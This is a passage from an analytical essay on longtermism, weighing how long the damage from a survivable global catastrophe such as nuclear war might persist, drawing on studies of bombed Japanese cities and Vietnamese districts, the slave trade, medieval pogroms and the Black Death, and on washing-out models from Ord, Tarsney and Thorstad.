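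Some people doubt that modern progress has been good, given its effects on the environment, animals, equality and traditional cultures. Beckstead disagrees, and adds that we can correct many of these problems with far less harm than hundreds of millions of deaths. Tomasik considers the possibility that a world that had used up its oil and minerals would become more democratic, because some political scientists think that plentiful resources encourage authoritarian rule. But the evidence is disputed, and some studies find instead that authoritarian governments extract resources faster.

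Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any society able to settle space must have stopped fighting itself, and might therefore be more moral than ours. Tomasik replied that dictatorship or fierce loyalty to one's own group can suppress internal fighting. Neither kind of society would necessarily care about outsiders.

People who care only about reducing suffering may judge these catastrophes differently. Tomasik at first thought that even they might want to prevent catastrophes, because a cooperative future would contain less suffering. In 2015 he became less hopeful about this argument, because some dangers, such as engineered diseases, seemed to have a significant chance of killing everyone rather than just causing chaos. On this view, extinction would prevent the suffering that humanity might otherwise spread through space. He still opposed supporting any catastrophe, and recommended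 work that people with other values could also accept.

### Total risk and the value of extra work

Beckstead's conclusion is about the total risk from each kind of catastrophe, which doesn't settle Shulman's point about neglect and what additional effort would achieve. To answer Shulman, Beckstead went through the main dangers one by one. He found that researchers paid very little attention to engineered pandemics of any size or to the use of advanced AI for oppression. Nuclear winter was neglected relative to the rest of nuclear policy, and he knew of no discussion of how geoengineering might cause extinction.

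He thought Shulman's point applied best to shelters that would help humanity recover from a disaster that might otherwise kill everyone. But his earlier research had found limited potential for additional work on them. Shulman agreed that neglect is only one factor in the value of extra work, and that the case for shelters was weaker because they already had funding for other reasons.

A shelter makes extinction less likely once a war has started, but it doesn't stop the war from damaging trust between the surviving countries. Tomasik therefore limits his argument to preventing disasters, and suspects that direct work on international cooperation would do more good than either prevention or shelters. A ceasefire or a safer system for controlling nuclear weapons would make both extinction and lasting damage less likely.

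### Later survival and the value of survival

In the loss-fraction formula, *S* is the relative chance of surviving later risks and *Q* is the relative value of the future if humanity survives them. Most of the mechanisms can affect both.

| After the catastrophe | How it could lower *S* | How it could lower *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific stall | Longer exposure to existing weapons and natural dangers | Science never returns |
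| Depleted resources | A slower recovery, with more time for a second disaster | Permanent limits on what civilization can do |
| Authoritarian advantage | Rulers start wars or suppress work on defences | Rulers make their power permanent |
| Harmful culture | Less cooperation against shared dangers | Worse values shape everything people build |
| War between states | New weapons kill everyone | Countries rush to build AI that serves only the winner |
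| Careless development of technology | An invention causes extinction | People survive an invention whose effects they can't undo |

Authoritarian rule could also raise *S* while lowering *Q*, since a state strong enough to crush all its rivals might prevent another world war. An analyst who looked only at extinction would then count that state's rise as an improvement. Whether an outcome lowers *S* or *Q* depends partly on definitions. Forethought's *Better Futures* would count a tyranny that left almost nothing worthwhile as a failure to survive, but in the formula used here it lowers *Q*.

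Putz's intuition is that the harm to the quality of surviving futures probably matters more than the added risk of an existential catastrophe. This comparison depends heavily on how long the harm lasts. A few dangerous decades can end humanity, even if conditions would later have returned to normal. But a temporary fall in trust or freedom changes *Q* little unless something, such as a permanent regime or an AI built during those years, carries the effects into the distant future.

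## What does history show about the lasting effects of disasters?

Wars, raids and plagues have hit some places much harder than others, so economists can compare those places decades or centuries later, though no past disaster can show whether damage lasts for many thousands of years. In the best-studied cases, population and income recovered within a generation or so, even after very heavy bombing. Distrust and hatred seem to have lasted for centuries in some places, but that evidence is more disputed.

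### Bombed cities in Japan

During the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half of the buildings and two-thirds of the productive capacity in 66 Japanese cities. They killed 300,000 people and left 40% of the residents homeless. Some cities lost as much as half of their population as people died or fled. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein used the bombing to test whether a temporary shock can permanently change a city's place in its country's economy.

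The bombing of Japan in the Second World War is useful for studying the lasting effects of disasters because how much damage a city suffered often depended on things unrelated to its economic prospects. Sapporo was largely out of the bombers' range. The second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki because clouds hid the primary target, Kokura.

Davis and Weinstein collected census figures for 303 cities from 1925 to 1965 and estimated the equation

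growth from 1947 to 1960 = *b* × growth from 1940 to 1947 + other factors,

where growth is the change in a city's share of the national population. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of wartime growth that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident. If *b* is 0, cities never regained what they lost, and if *b* is −1, they regained all of it. The estimate was −1.05, so the typical city was back to its old relative size within 15 years of the war. After allowing for how fast each city was growing before the war, they found that about three-quarters of the loss had disappeared by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

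Government aid for rebuilding explains little of the postwar population growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their populations grew by between 55% and 96% from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

A more serious objection is that most of the missing people were refugees, who may have gone home. In the cities that had casualties, the average death rate was only 1%. But the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 8.5% of Nagasaki's residents and 20.8% of Hiroshima's, and both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years. The natural advantages that the researchers could measure didn't explain this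 recovery.

*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein's follow-up study of 114 Japanese cities, found that a city typically regained its share of the country's manufacturing as well as its share of the population. But both measures are relative, so if the war had made every Japanese city permanently 10% smaller, each city's share would be unchanged and the method would show a full recovery.

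### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Japan was already industrialized, so its cities might have recovered more easily than poorer places would. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) studied one of the poorest countries ever to go through a major bombing campaign. By weight, the United States dropped at least three times as many bombs in the Vietnam War as it had in the Second World War. In Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

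Economic theory allows for both recovery and lasting poverty after a disaster. In the standard model of growth, a place that loses machines and buildings grows unusually fast until it catches up, because new investment there is so productive. In a *poverty trap*, people become so poor that they must spend everything on survival. They can't save or invest, so the place stays poor.

Miguel and Roland compared 584 Vietnamese districts using American military records of the bombs, missiles and rockets that fell on each one. A simple comparison would make bombing appear to have reduced poverty, because the United States avoided bombing near China, where some of Vietnam's poorest districts are. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. The heaviest fighting took place near this line, which American and Soviet negotiators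 had fixed in 1954 for reasons unrelated to local economies. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*, meaning that it affects how much bombing a district received but should have no other effect on how poor the district is now.

By this method, going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, at a time when 41% of the whole population was poor. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Literacy was no lower in heavily bombed districts, and more households there had electricity. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster, and the difference had almost disappeared by 2002.

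"The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam" placed every district about two degrees of latitude too far north, a serious mistake because the study depends on distance from a line of latitude. In a corrigendum, Miguel and Roland redid the analysis with the correct locations and reported that their estimates changed only modestly.

Some damage may have lasted in Quang Tri, where the bombing was worst. Poverty was still high there, though Miguel and Roland call the link to the war speculative. Elsewhere, the government helped recovery by investing more in heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s, and foreign donors contributed to reconstruction. Laos, which American aircraft also bombed heavily, may have done worse. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of the war has held back the country's growth and kept it among the world's poorest.

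The larger limitation is that a comparison between districts can't detect harm to the whole country. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland suggest that Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, but the three countries differed in many other ways. Studies of whole countries are somewhat reassuring. Miguel and Roland cite work by Organski and Kugler, who found that economies returned to their earlier growth trends 15 to 20 years after the world wars, in both capitalist and socialist countries.

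None of this research measures the kind of damage that most worries people who doubt there would be a full recovery. The war decided who would govern Vietnam, and every district has lived under the same government since. If that government is better or worse than the one Vietnam would otherwise have had, the difference could be the war's most important long-term effect, but comparing districts would not reveal it.

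### The slave trade and mistrust

Research on attitudes gives a less hopeful picture. For more than 400 years, slave traders shipped people out of Africa. At first they relied mostly on wars and large raids, but later people also kidnapped and tricked their neighbours, partly to get guns for protection. In the 1840s a missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had been enslaved. Around 40% had been kidnapped, and almost 20% had been sold by relatives or friends.

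*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) found that people from ethnic groups that lost more members to the slave trade were less trusting in 2005. It matched shipping records to a survey in which about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups said how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council and others. The pattern held for all five measures of trust. An increase of one standard deviation in a group's losses, roughly the typical difference between groups, went with a fall in trust of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations.

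The slave trade has only a small effect on any one person's trust in their neighbours, accounting for about 1% of the differences between individuals. The effect could still matter for a society if slightly lower trust among millions of people weakens courts and governments.

An alternative explanation is that slave traders found it easier to take people from groups that were already distrustful. Nunn and Wantchekon adjusted for colonial rule and for how prosperous and politically developed each group had been before colonization, which made little difference. They calculated that unmeasured factors would need to be 3 to 11 times as influential as the measured ones to account for the whole result. They also used a group's distance from the coast as an instrument for its losses to the slave trade, since groups near the sea lost more people and had no overseas trade before the slave trade began.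 Africans whose ancestors lived farther inland are more trusting today, while distance from the coast has no clear relationship with trust in Europe and Asia.

Nunn and Wantchekon then asked whether the slave trade changed people's beliefs or the institutions around them. People who move away from their ancestral home keep their beliefs but no longer live under its courts and chiefs. The researchers therefore compared the history of each person's ethnic group with the history of the place where that person now lives. They estimated that beliefs and values account for at least twice as much of the effect as surroundings do.

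Even so, the mistrust may be fading. Low trust and bad institutions could sustain each other indefinitely, or the effects of a shock that lasted four centuries may not have worn off after one. Nunn and Wantchekon cite research on Germany, where 45 years of division left people in the East more favourable to government intervention than people in the West. The researchers expected that gap to close within 20 to 40 years of reunification. If mistrust in Africa took as long to fade as the slave trade lasted, it would be gone a few centuries from now. The survey measured trust at only one time, so it can't show whether the mistrust is fading.

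### Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes

The longest-lasting effect in this literature concerns hatred of Jews in Germany. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and people in most towns with a Jewish community murdered its members. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares towns where this happened with towns where it didn't, among 325 where Jews lived in both the fourteenth century and the 1920s.

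| Outcome | Towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Vote for the Nazi Party in 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938, where there was one | 93.8% | 79.1% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |

The first row looks the most dramatic, but it rests on very few events, with 19 attacks in one group of towns and one in the other. Two more attacks in the second group would have raised its rate to 3.4%. The consistency across different measures is more convincing than any single measure.

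Voigtländer and Voth used the 1928 election because the Nazi Party was still campaigning mainly on its extreme views. Once the party began to attract protest voters during the Depression, a town's medieval history became a weaker predictor of its vote, and by 1933 it was no longer a predictor.

Antisemitism lasted even though few Jews remained in Germany by 1550 and large numbers didn't return until the seventeenth century. Voigtländer and Voth think parents passed it on to their children, with help from church sculptures, plays and festivals. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a massacre of 1337 every year until 1968. The towns were also small, and before 1820 new arrivals made up only about 2% of their population per generation.

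The past had less influence in places where people moved more. Voigtländer and Voth found no link between medieval and modern antisemitism in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, and a much weaker link in cities that grew quickly after 1750. If migration and trade make parents less likely to pass their attitudes on to their children, a harmful culture might last longer in the isolated settlements of a collapsed world than in a modern city.

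The study offers limited evidence about the effects of disasters because Voigtländer and Voth treat the pogroms as a sign of antisemitism that already existed. Towns that attacked Jews during the plague had also attacked them more often before it than other towns had. The plague gave people a pretext to act on their hatred, but there is no sign that it created that hatred. The German towns show that a value can last for six centuries, but arguing that a catastrophe can create one requires the African evidence.

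### Kelly's criticism

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many findings of this kind could be illusions. Places near each other tend to be alike in ways such as income, religion and soil, so a researcher who treats 300 neighbouring towns as 300 independent pieces of evidence may have only a few. If antisemitic violence in 1349 and Nazi voting in 1928 both happened to be common in one corner of Germany, hundreds of towns would seem to show a link when there was only one coincidence.

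Kelly showed how easily this happens by inventing data. He generated random numbers for places on a map, with similar values for neighbouring places, and tested whether one set "explained" another. The standard tests showed strong relationships far too often. He then replaced the historical variable in more than two dozen published studies with this random noise. In many of them, the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did.

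Both studies on attitudes contain a partial defence. Nunn and Wantchekon found that the uncertainty in their results barely changed when they recalculated it assuming that places within five degrees of each other are related. But five degrees is only about 550 kilometres, and similarities across Africa can extend much farther. Their comparison with Europe and Asia helps more, because it shows that people who live near the sea aren't generally less trusting.

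Voigtländer and Voth have the better answer to Kelly's criticism, because they compared each town with its nearest neighbours that had a different history of medieval pogroms. These were typically about 20 miles away, so a coincidence between whole regions couldn't produce the result. In these comparisons, a medieval pogrom raised the chance of an attack in the 1920s by 8 percentage points and the Nazi vote by about 1 percentage point, much the same as in the full sample. Neighbouring towns can still differ in unmeasured ways, which is a different problem from the one Kelly identified.

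His criticism also applies to findings of recovery. If Vietnamese districts are less independent of one another than they seem, the range of plausible effects on poverty is wider than the published one, and lasting harm is harder to rule out. Miguel and Roland report that their results hardly changed when they allowed for similarities between nearby districts, but this check depends on how far those similarities extend.

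Another reason for caution about attitudes is that researchers look for persistence where they suspect it, and many values have changed quickly. Voigtländer and Voth themselves point out how radically views on homosexuality and working women have changed since the 1960s. The studies provide good evidence that harm to values can last for centuries, but little evidence of how often it does.

### The Black Death

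The Black Death is the closest historical event in scale to the imagined nuclear war. Beckstead's GiveWell post gives estimates of 75 to 200 million deaths between 1346 and 1350, or 17–45% of the world's population, including 30–60% of Europe's.

Life improved for many survivors in western Europe. The plague killed workers and left fields, tools and buildings intact, so each survivor had more land and employers had to compete for labour. English landowners persuaded the government to cap wages by law in 1351, but wages rose anyway. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a labourer's pay bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague. Serfs, who owed their lord unpaid work and couldn't leave without permission, could now run away to someone who offered better terms. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared in England.

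The opposite happened in much of eastern Europe, where over the next few centuries landlords in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia forced peasants to do more unpaid work and took away their freedom to move. Labour was scarce there too, which gave landlords a reason to stop workers from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar pointed out in 1970 that scarcity alone doesn't determine whether workers gain or lose. They gain if employers must compete for them and lose if the state helps employers hold on to them.

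Historians disagree about why the two halves of Europe diverged. Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that peasants in the west could resist their lords because they had stronger village communities than peasants in the east. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly argue in *Why Nations Fail* that the plague turned small differences between east and west into large ones. Others give more weight to the later boom in grain exports, which made forced labour on eastern estates more profitable. Since eastern serfdom became most severe long after 1350, the plague can't be the whole explanation.

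If Brenner or Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the same shock pushed institutions in opposite directions depending on who already held power. A catastrophe today could then either raise or lower the relative value of the future, *Q* in the loss-fraction formula. This gives some support to the view that a disaster needn't leave worse institutions behind, but little reassurance, because serfdom in the east lasted for centuries and Russia didn't abolish it until 1861.

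Europe eventually recovered its population after the plague and went on to industrialize. This doesn't show that civilization can survive almost anything with its prospects intact because, as Beckstead replied, the plague came too early to interrupt modern progress. A society in which nearly everyone farms can lose a third of its people and carry on farming, but one that depends on a few thousand specialists to make computer chips or vaccines may not be able to keep making them after such a loss.

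The reply is sound, but it also means that nobody can use the plague to prove that modern progress would survive such a shock, or that it wouldn't. Beckstead finds little in the twentieth century to settle the matter. He thinks the world wars mostly don't seem to have endangered progress, though one could argue that the Second World War might have ended in a way that did.

### Did ordinary people gain from past collapses?

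Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, takes the optimistic reading of history further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls large states and empires "Goliaths" because they are built on domination, with a small elite extracting wealth from everyone else. When such a state collapsed, its subjects could often escape taxes, forced labour and conscription. Records describe these collapses as disasters partly because the elite wrote the records. Skeletons from former Roman territory suggest that people grew taller and healthier after the western empire fell.

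If Kemp is right, it is misleading to call any return to the previous order "recovery". The collapse of a brutal empire might improve the future, and the lasting damage might come from rebuilding it.

The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, however, argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that ordinary people lost a great deal of material comfort. Under the empire, even farmers used good pottery and lived under tiled roofs, and in places such as Britain both nearly vanished afterwards. Height is also an ambiguous measure. If war, hunger and disease kill many people, the survivors have more food each, and their children may grow taller. Measuring only the survivors' height would make the Black Death look beneficial. A fair assessment has to count the people who died and those who were never born because the population stayed small.

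Kemp doesn't expect people to benefit from a collapse today. Romans who lost their government could go back to farming, while most people in rich countries wouldn't know how to grow their own food. Past states also fought with swords, whereas a collapsing state today might have nuclear weapons. Still, his argument is a good reason to ask, about any catastrophe, whether the institutions it destroys were worth keeping.

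### From local disasters to a global one

All of the places that recovered were part of a larger world that still functioned. People in Hiroshima could buy steel and food from other cities, since about 80% of the cities in Davis and Weinstein's data came through the bombing almost unharmed. Bombed and unbombed Japanese cities also both received money for food and industry, so comparing them doesn't measure how much that support contributed to recovery. A global nuclear war might leave some countries undamaged, but they would have far more people to help and would face food shortages of their own.

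In the model that Miguel and Roland used, if workers and money can move freely, they go wherever they can earn the most, until bombed and unbombed districts are equally rich. This happens even if the war has pushed the entire country into a poverty trap. So even when damaged places catch up with their neighbours, the war may have permanently harmed all of them. After a global catastrophe, there would be no undamaged world to compare with.

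The evidence that values last is easier to apply, because parents pass beliefs to their children without outside help. Most of the forces that weakened old hatreds in Germany, such as trade, migration and growing cities, would also be weaker after a collapse. But this evidence, too, comes from differences between groups within a larger society, so it can't show what happens when everyone's values shift at once and no group remains as a better example.

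Six hundred years is also very short compared with the futures at issue. If a war makes every year 2% worse for 600 years and the effect then vanishes, the total loss equals 12 years of civilization. In a future of a million years, that is about one part in 80,000, whereas a permanent 2% reduction would equal a loss of 20,000 years. The historical record contains good evidence of temporary losses but no direct evidence of permanent ones, because no study can follow an effect for longer than there are records. The record can support a belief in permanent damage only indirectly, by showing that mistrust or oppression can last long enough to affect a decision that later generations can't reverse.

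## How long would the damage have to last?

Many people expect the effects of almost any event short of extinction to *wash out*, meaning that they fade or that later events overtake them. For example, empires fall, and each generation revises its parents' beliefs. Extinction doesn't wash out, because nobody is left to reverse it. If the effects of everything else do, the damage from a catastrophe that civilization survives could never matter nearly as much as extinction.

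Ord argues that this objection does not apply to existential catastrophes because they could happen in our own time, they would rule out recovery, and people acting together could prevent them. A nuclear war that left the world somewhat more authoritarian could also happen soon and is also preventable, but later generations might undo the harm.

### Damage that fades

Ord represents a temporary change with a *decay curve*, *d*(*t*), the share of the original effect that remains at time *t*. The curve starts at 1 and falls. It might reach zero by a certain date, approach zero without ever reaching it, or level off above zero, leaving a smaller permanent effect. In a simpler version, the effect keeps its full strength for a set period and then vanishes.

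Suppose the imagined war makes the world 5% worse, and the damage then shrinks by the same proportion every year, with a mean life of 10,000 years. The decay curve is *e*^(−*t*/10,000), so about 37% of the damage remains after 10,000 years and less than 1% after 50,000. If every year would otherwise have been equally valuable, the total loss is

0.05 × ∫ *e*^(−*t*/10,000) d*t* ≈ 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 years' worth of value.

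That is 0.05% of the total in a future of a million years. The simpler version gives the same answer if the damage stays at full strength for 10,000 years. The table shows the same calculation for other mean lives, and its last column applies the break-even rule.

| Mean life of a 5% loss | Years' worth of value lost | Share of a million-year future | How many times as likely as extinction it must be to match it |
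|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 5 | 0.0005% | 200,000 |
| 10,000 years | 500 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 years | 5,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 million years | 31,600 | 3.2% | 32 |
| Permanent | 50,000 | 5% | 20 |

Ord calls a change lasting if it persists on the same scale as humanity's whole future. He suggests a tenth of that future as a rough threshold, though he admits that any cut-off is arbitrary. In a million-year future, the threshold would be 100,000 years, about twenty times as long as recorded history. Damage could last for many centuries after cities and technology were rebuilt and still fall far short of that threshold. But if humanity had only 6,000 years left, mistrust that lasted for 600 years would qualify.

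Damage also counts as a loss only until the same thing would have happened anyway. Ord considers this a serious problem for many supposedly permanent improvements, but less of a problem when something irreplaceable is at stake or when society's values are about to become fixed.

### Events that erase the difference

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney models how later events can cancel the effects of what we do today. Longtermism is roughly the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Tarsney studies attempts to put the world into a lasting better state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Such an attempt has a long effect only if both states are hard to leave.

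An *exogenous nullifying event* is a later event that puts the world into one of the two states, whichever it was in before. "Exogenous" means our present choice doesn't affect the event's probability. If the better state is one in which an intelligent civilization exists, a later extinction is a nullifying event. So is the rise of a new civilization after humanity has died out, either from another species on Earth or from elsewhere in space. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the original danger.

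If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened by time *t* is *e*^(−*rt*). This has the same shape as the decay curve above, with a mean life of 1/*r*. The expected value of an action is then

*p* × ∫ *D*(*t*) × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where

- *p* is the amount by which the action raises the probability of being in the better state when the far future begins, which Tarsney sets at 1,000 years from now
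- *D*(*t*) is the difference in value per year between the two states
- *r* is the rate of nullifying events

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of giving away $1 million. The money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life if it goes to public health in poor countries. It could instead fund research into pandemics that could end civilization, slightly raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To get a deliberately low figure for this increase, *p*, Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's labour over that period could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

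In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, for up to 500 million years. In the other, people start settling other stars when the far future begins. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. The average star supports 300 million people. The table shows the value of the pandemic grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

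| Average time between nullifying events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, the pandemic grant does more good if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Without space settlement, *r* must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years, a condition that would be very hard for a civilization on a single planet to meet.

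These thresholds depend heavily on low estimates. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system one day supports a hundred times as much value as it does now, the Earth-only threshold rises to about 0.006, or one event every 170 years. Tarsney also points out that nobody knows *r*, and that even a small chance of a very low rate can dominate the calculation. Suppose someone gives space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is one event per million years or less. The pandemic grant is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant. Tarsney worries that relying on such small chances may be fanaticism.

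Uncertainty about persistence matters in the same way for lasting damage. Suppose a 5% loss has a 99% chance of fading with a mean life of 1,000 years and a 1% chance of being permanent. If the future lasts a million years and each year would be equally valuable without the damage, the expected loss is about 550 years' worth of value, 500 of which come from the 1% chance of permanence. An estimate based only on how long the damage will probably last would therefore miss most of the expected loss.

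Tarsney suspects that nullifying events are more common for changes to values and institutions than for survival. Later generations could undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail to. This seems right for most reforms, but Tarsney doesn't estimate the rates.

Damage that fades matters even less if value grows over time. If value grew with the cube of time throughout a million-year future, nearly all of it would come after the damage had faded. The 5% loss with a mean life of 10,000 years would then reduce total value by only about one part in 80 million, compared with one part in 2,000 if every year were equally valuable.

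### The value of preventing extinction

Nullifying events also limit the value of preventing extinction. If humanity survives one danger and another kills everyone a few thousand years later, surviving the first danger gained only those few thousand years.

Suppose the chance of humanity dying out from other causes is 1 in 100,000 per year. Humanity would then last another 100,000 years on average, so preventing extinction today would gain 100,000 years' worth of value. The 5% loss with a mean life of 10,000 years would remove about 455 years' worth, slightly less than 500 because humanity might die out before the damage has faded. The loss fraction is therefore about 0.45%, nine times the figure for a guaranteed million-year future. If the annual chance of dying out is 1 in 10,000, the loss fraction is 2.5%.

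When value is constant over time, the general formula is

loss fraction = *x* × *h* / (*h* + *f*),

where *x* is the initial proportional loss, *h* is the annual rate of extinction from other causes and *f* is the rate at which the damage fades. What matters is how long the damage lasts compared with how long civilization lasts. Someone who thinks civilization is fragile therefore has less reason to dismiss damage that fades, although in a short future every long-term effect is smaller compared with the immediate deaths.

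In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for people who prioritize preventing existential catastrophe. If the risks are high, preventing one catastrophe achieves less because another will probably follow, but if they are low, it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent.

One possible reply is that the risk is high now but will soon fall, for example because people will spread to other planets. Tarsney calls this plausible but speculative. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it might do little against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Few of the greatest dangers people worry about today could have been imagined a century ago, so new ones may replace them.

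### Populations that don't grow back

The washing-out objection assumes that something pulls the world back towards its old path. For population, Alexandrie and Eden call this assumption *Recovery*, meaning that any change that doesn't end in extinction is temporary. But in standard economic models of fertility, a nuclear war that destroys half of the people and half of the capital leaves the population permanently halved.

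This result depends on parents deciding how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not on the size of the population. The models also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that half as many workers with half as many machines produce half as much. The smaller world is then a scaled-down copy of the old one, so nothing makes its population catch up.

The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden consider a programme that hands out bed nets against malaria and gives each person it saves an average share of the world's capital. The nets cost about $5,000 per life saved and the capital about $40,000, so $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life. In the model, this tiny proportional increase in a population of 8 billion is permanent. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, as Greaves and MacAskill have estimated, the $100 adds about 275 billion lives. Greaves and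 MacAskill estimate that spending $100 on preventing extinction from engineered or natural diseases adds 200 million.

Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking these figures literally because they rest on the same long-run assumption about fertility as the halved-population case. If limits on land or energy began to determine population size again, extra people would leave less room for others, and the effect of the bed nets would disappear. The return of those limits would be what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. The bed nets come out roughly 1,400 times ahead, so they would lose their advantage if the limits returned before about one in 1,400 of those future people had lived.

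Alexandrie and Eden suggest two ways such limits could return. Families that want many children might gradually make up more of the population, or AI might let the economy grow until it runs out of land or energy. But resource limits can make some damage permanent. If farmland determines how many people can live, permanently destroying a tenth of it would reduce the population by a tenth for as long as that limit holds. This part of their argument doesn't depend on modern fertility decisions.

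### Effects that nobody can predict

Thorstad doubts that many of our choices have large, predictable effects on the far future. Part of his evidence is that places such as Hiroshima and the bombed districts of Vietnam recovered quickly. Where researchers do find lasting effects, he adds, the short-term effects were usually about as important. The slave trade, for example, may have affected how much people trust each other today, but it also killed and enslaved millions of people.

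He therefore expects the probability of a long-term effect to fall faster than its size grows. Suppose, for example, that an action's long-term effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of ten lives. The chance of a benefit greater than fifty lives is then below one in a million, so enormous benefits add almost nothing to the expected value.

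This is good evidence about ordinary choices but much weaker evidence about a global catastrophe. Thorstad himself notes that the atomic bombs helped end a major war, an effect that comparing city populations would not reveal.

Thorstad also doubts that we can tell whether lasting effects would be good or bad. A careless driver might kill someone who would have founded a world government, or might kill that person's chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage surely changed the modern world, but it is still very hard to say whether for better or worse. When we know this little, the possible good and bad effects largely cancel out in expectation.

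An effect may be huge and permanent and still have an expected value close to zero if we can't predict whether it will be good or bad. For example, if an action has a 50.1% chance of making the whole future 1% better and a 49.9% chance of making it 1% worse, its expected benefit is only 0.002%. Better evidence could change that figure. Fading is a different problem because it reduces the total harm the damage does, and better evidence couldn't make the damage last longer.

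The Vietnam War has had a lasting effect on who governs Vietnam, but it is hard to judge how good or bad that effect is for the distant future. It is much clearer that the censorship and hereditary rank left by the imagined war would be harmful, and the main doubt is whether they would last.

Thorstad borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson to show how much weight an unreliable forecast deserves. Before seeing any forecast, we expect an action's effect to be zero on average. If a forecast then puts the effect at *s*, we should expect *D* × *s*, where

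*D* = 1 / (1 + variance of the forecast's error / variance of our initial estimate).

If the error has 99 times the variance of our initial estimate, *D* is 1%, so a forecast gain of 100 lives counts as a gain of one. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb, 2021) uses a similar model in which the errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. If the errors grow quickly enough, even an effect that lasts forever has a finite expected value.

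There are good reasons to expect large errors. Thorstad found only a few studies of how accurate forecasts are even 20 to 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed. Most experts refuse to forecast centuries ahead. The value of a future society also depends on many things, including health, education and population size.

Attempts to prevent catastrophes can also backfire. Thorstad gives the example of effective altruists putting at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the AI industry more careful. He points out that the money may instead have helped OpenAI build dangerous systems.

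He accepts that asteroids are an exception. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and the US-funded Space Guard Survey found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. To judge the long-term value of preventing extinction by an asteroid, we mainly need to know whether humanity's continued existence is good.

Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we can't justifiably believe that anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He thinks we can't even say that nuclear war or human extinction would be more likely to have bad consequences than good ones that far ahead. If he is right, unpredictability gives us no reason to prefer preventing extinction to preventing lasting damage, because it undermines the case for both.

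But his argument concerns a very distant period, and much of the value at stake may come sooner. In Tarsney's model with space settlement and one nullifying event every 100,000 years, 99% of the pandemic grant's value comes within about a million years.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, reply to this kind of doubt by separating two claims. *Minimal longtermism* holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources towards preventing existential catastrophes caused by technology. *Expansive longtermism* adds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, and that far-future effects matter most in nearly every decision. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments support only the minimal claim. There is a clear reason why the effects of an existential catastrophe would last, while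 most other ways of influencing the far future depend on more speculative chains of cause and effect.

That concession weakens the case for trying to improve the distant future through everyday choices or general social reform. It matters less to the case for preventing a nuclear war that humanity would survive, because Greaves and Tarsney count avoiding conflict between great powers among the clearest ways to reduce existential risk. Someone could support that work for its effect on extinction risk alone and treat preventing lasting damage as an uncertain extra benefit.

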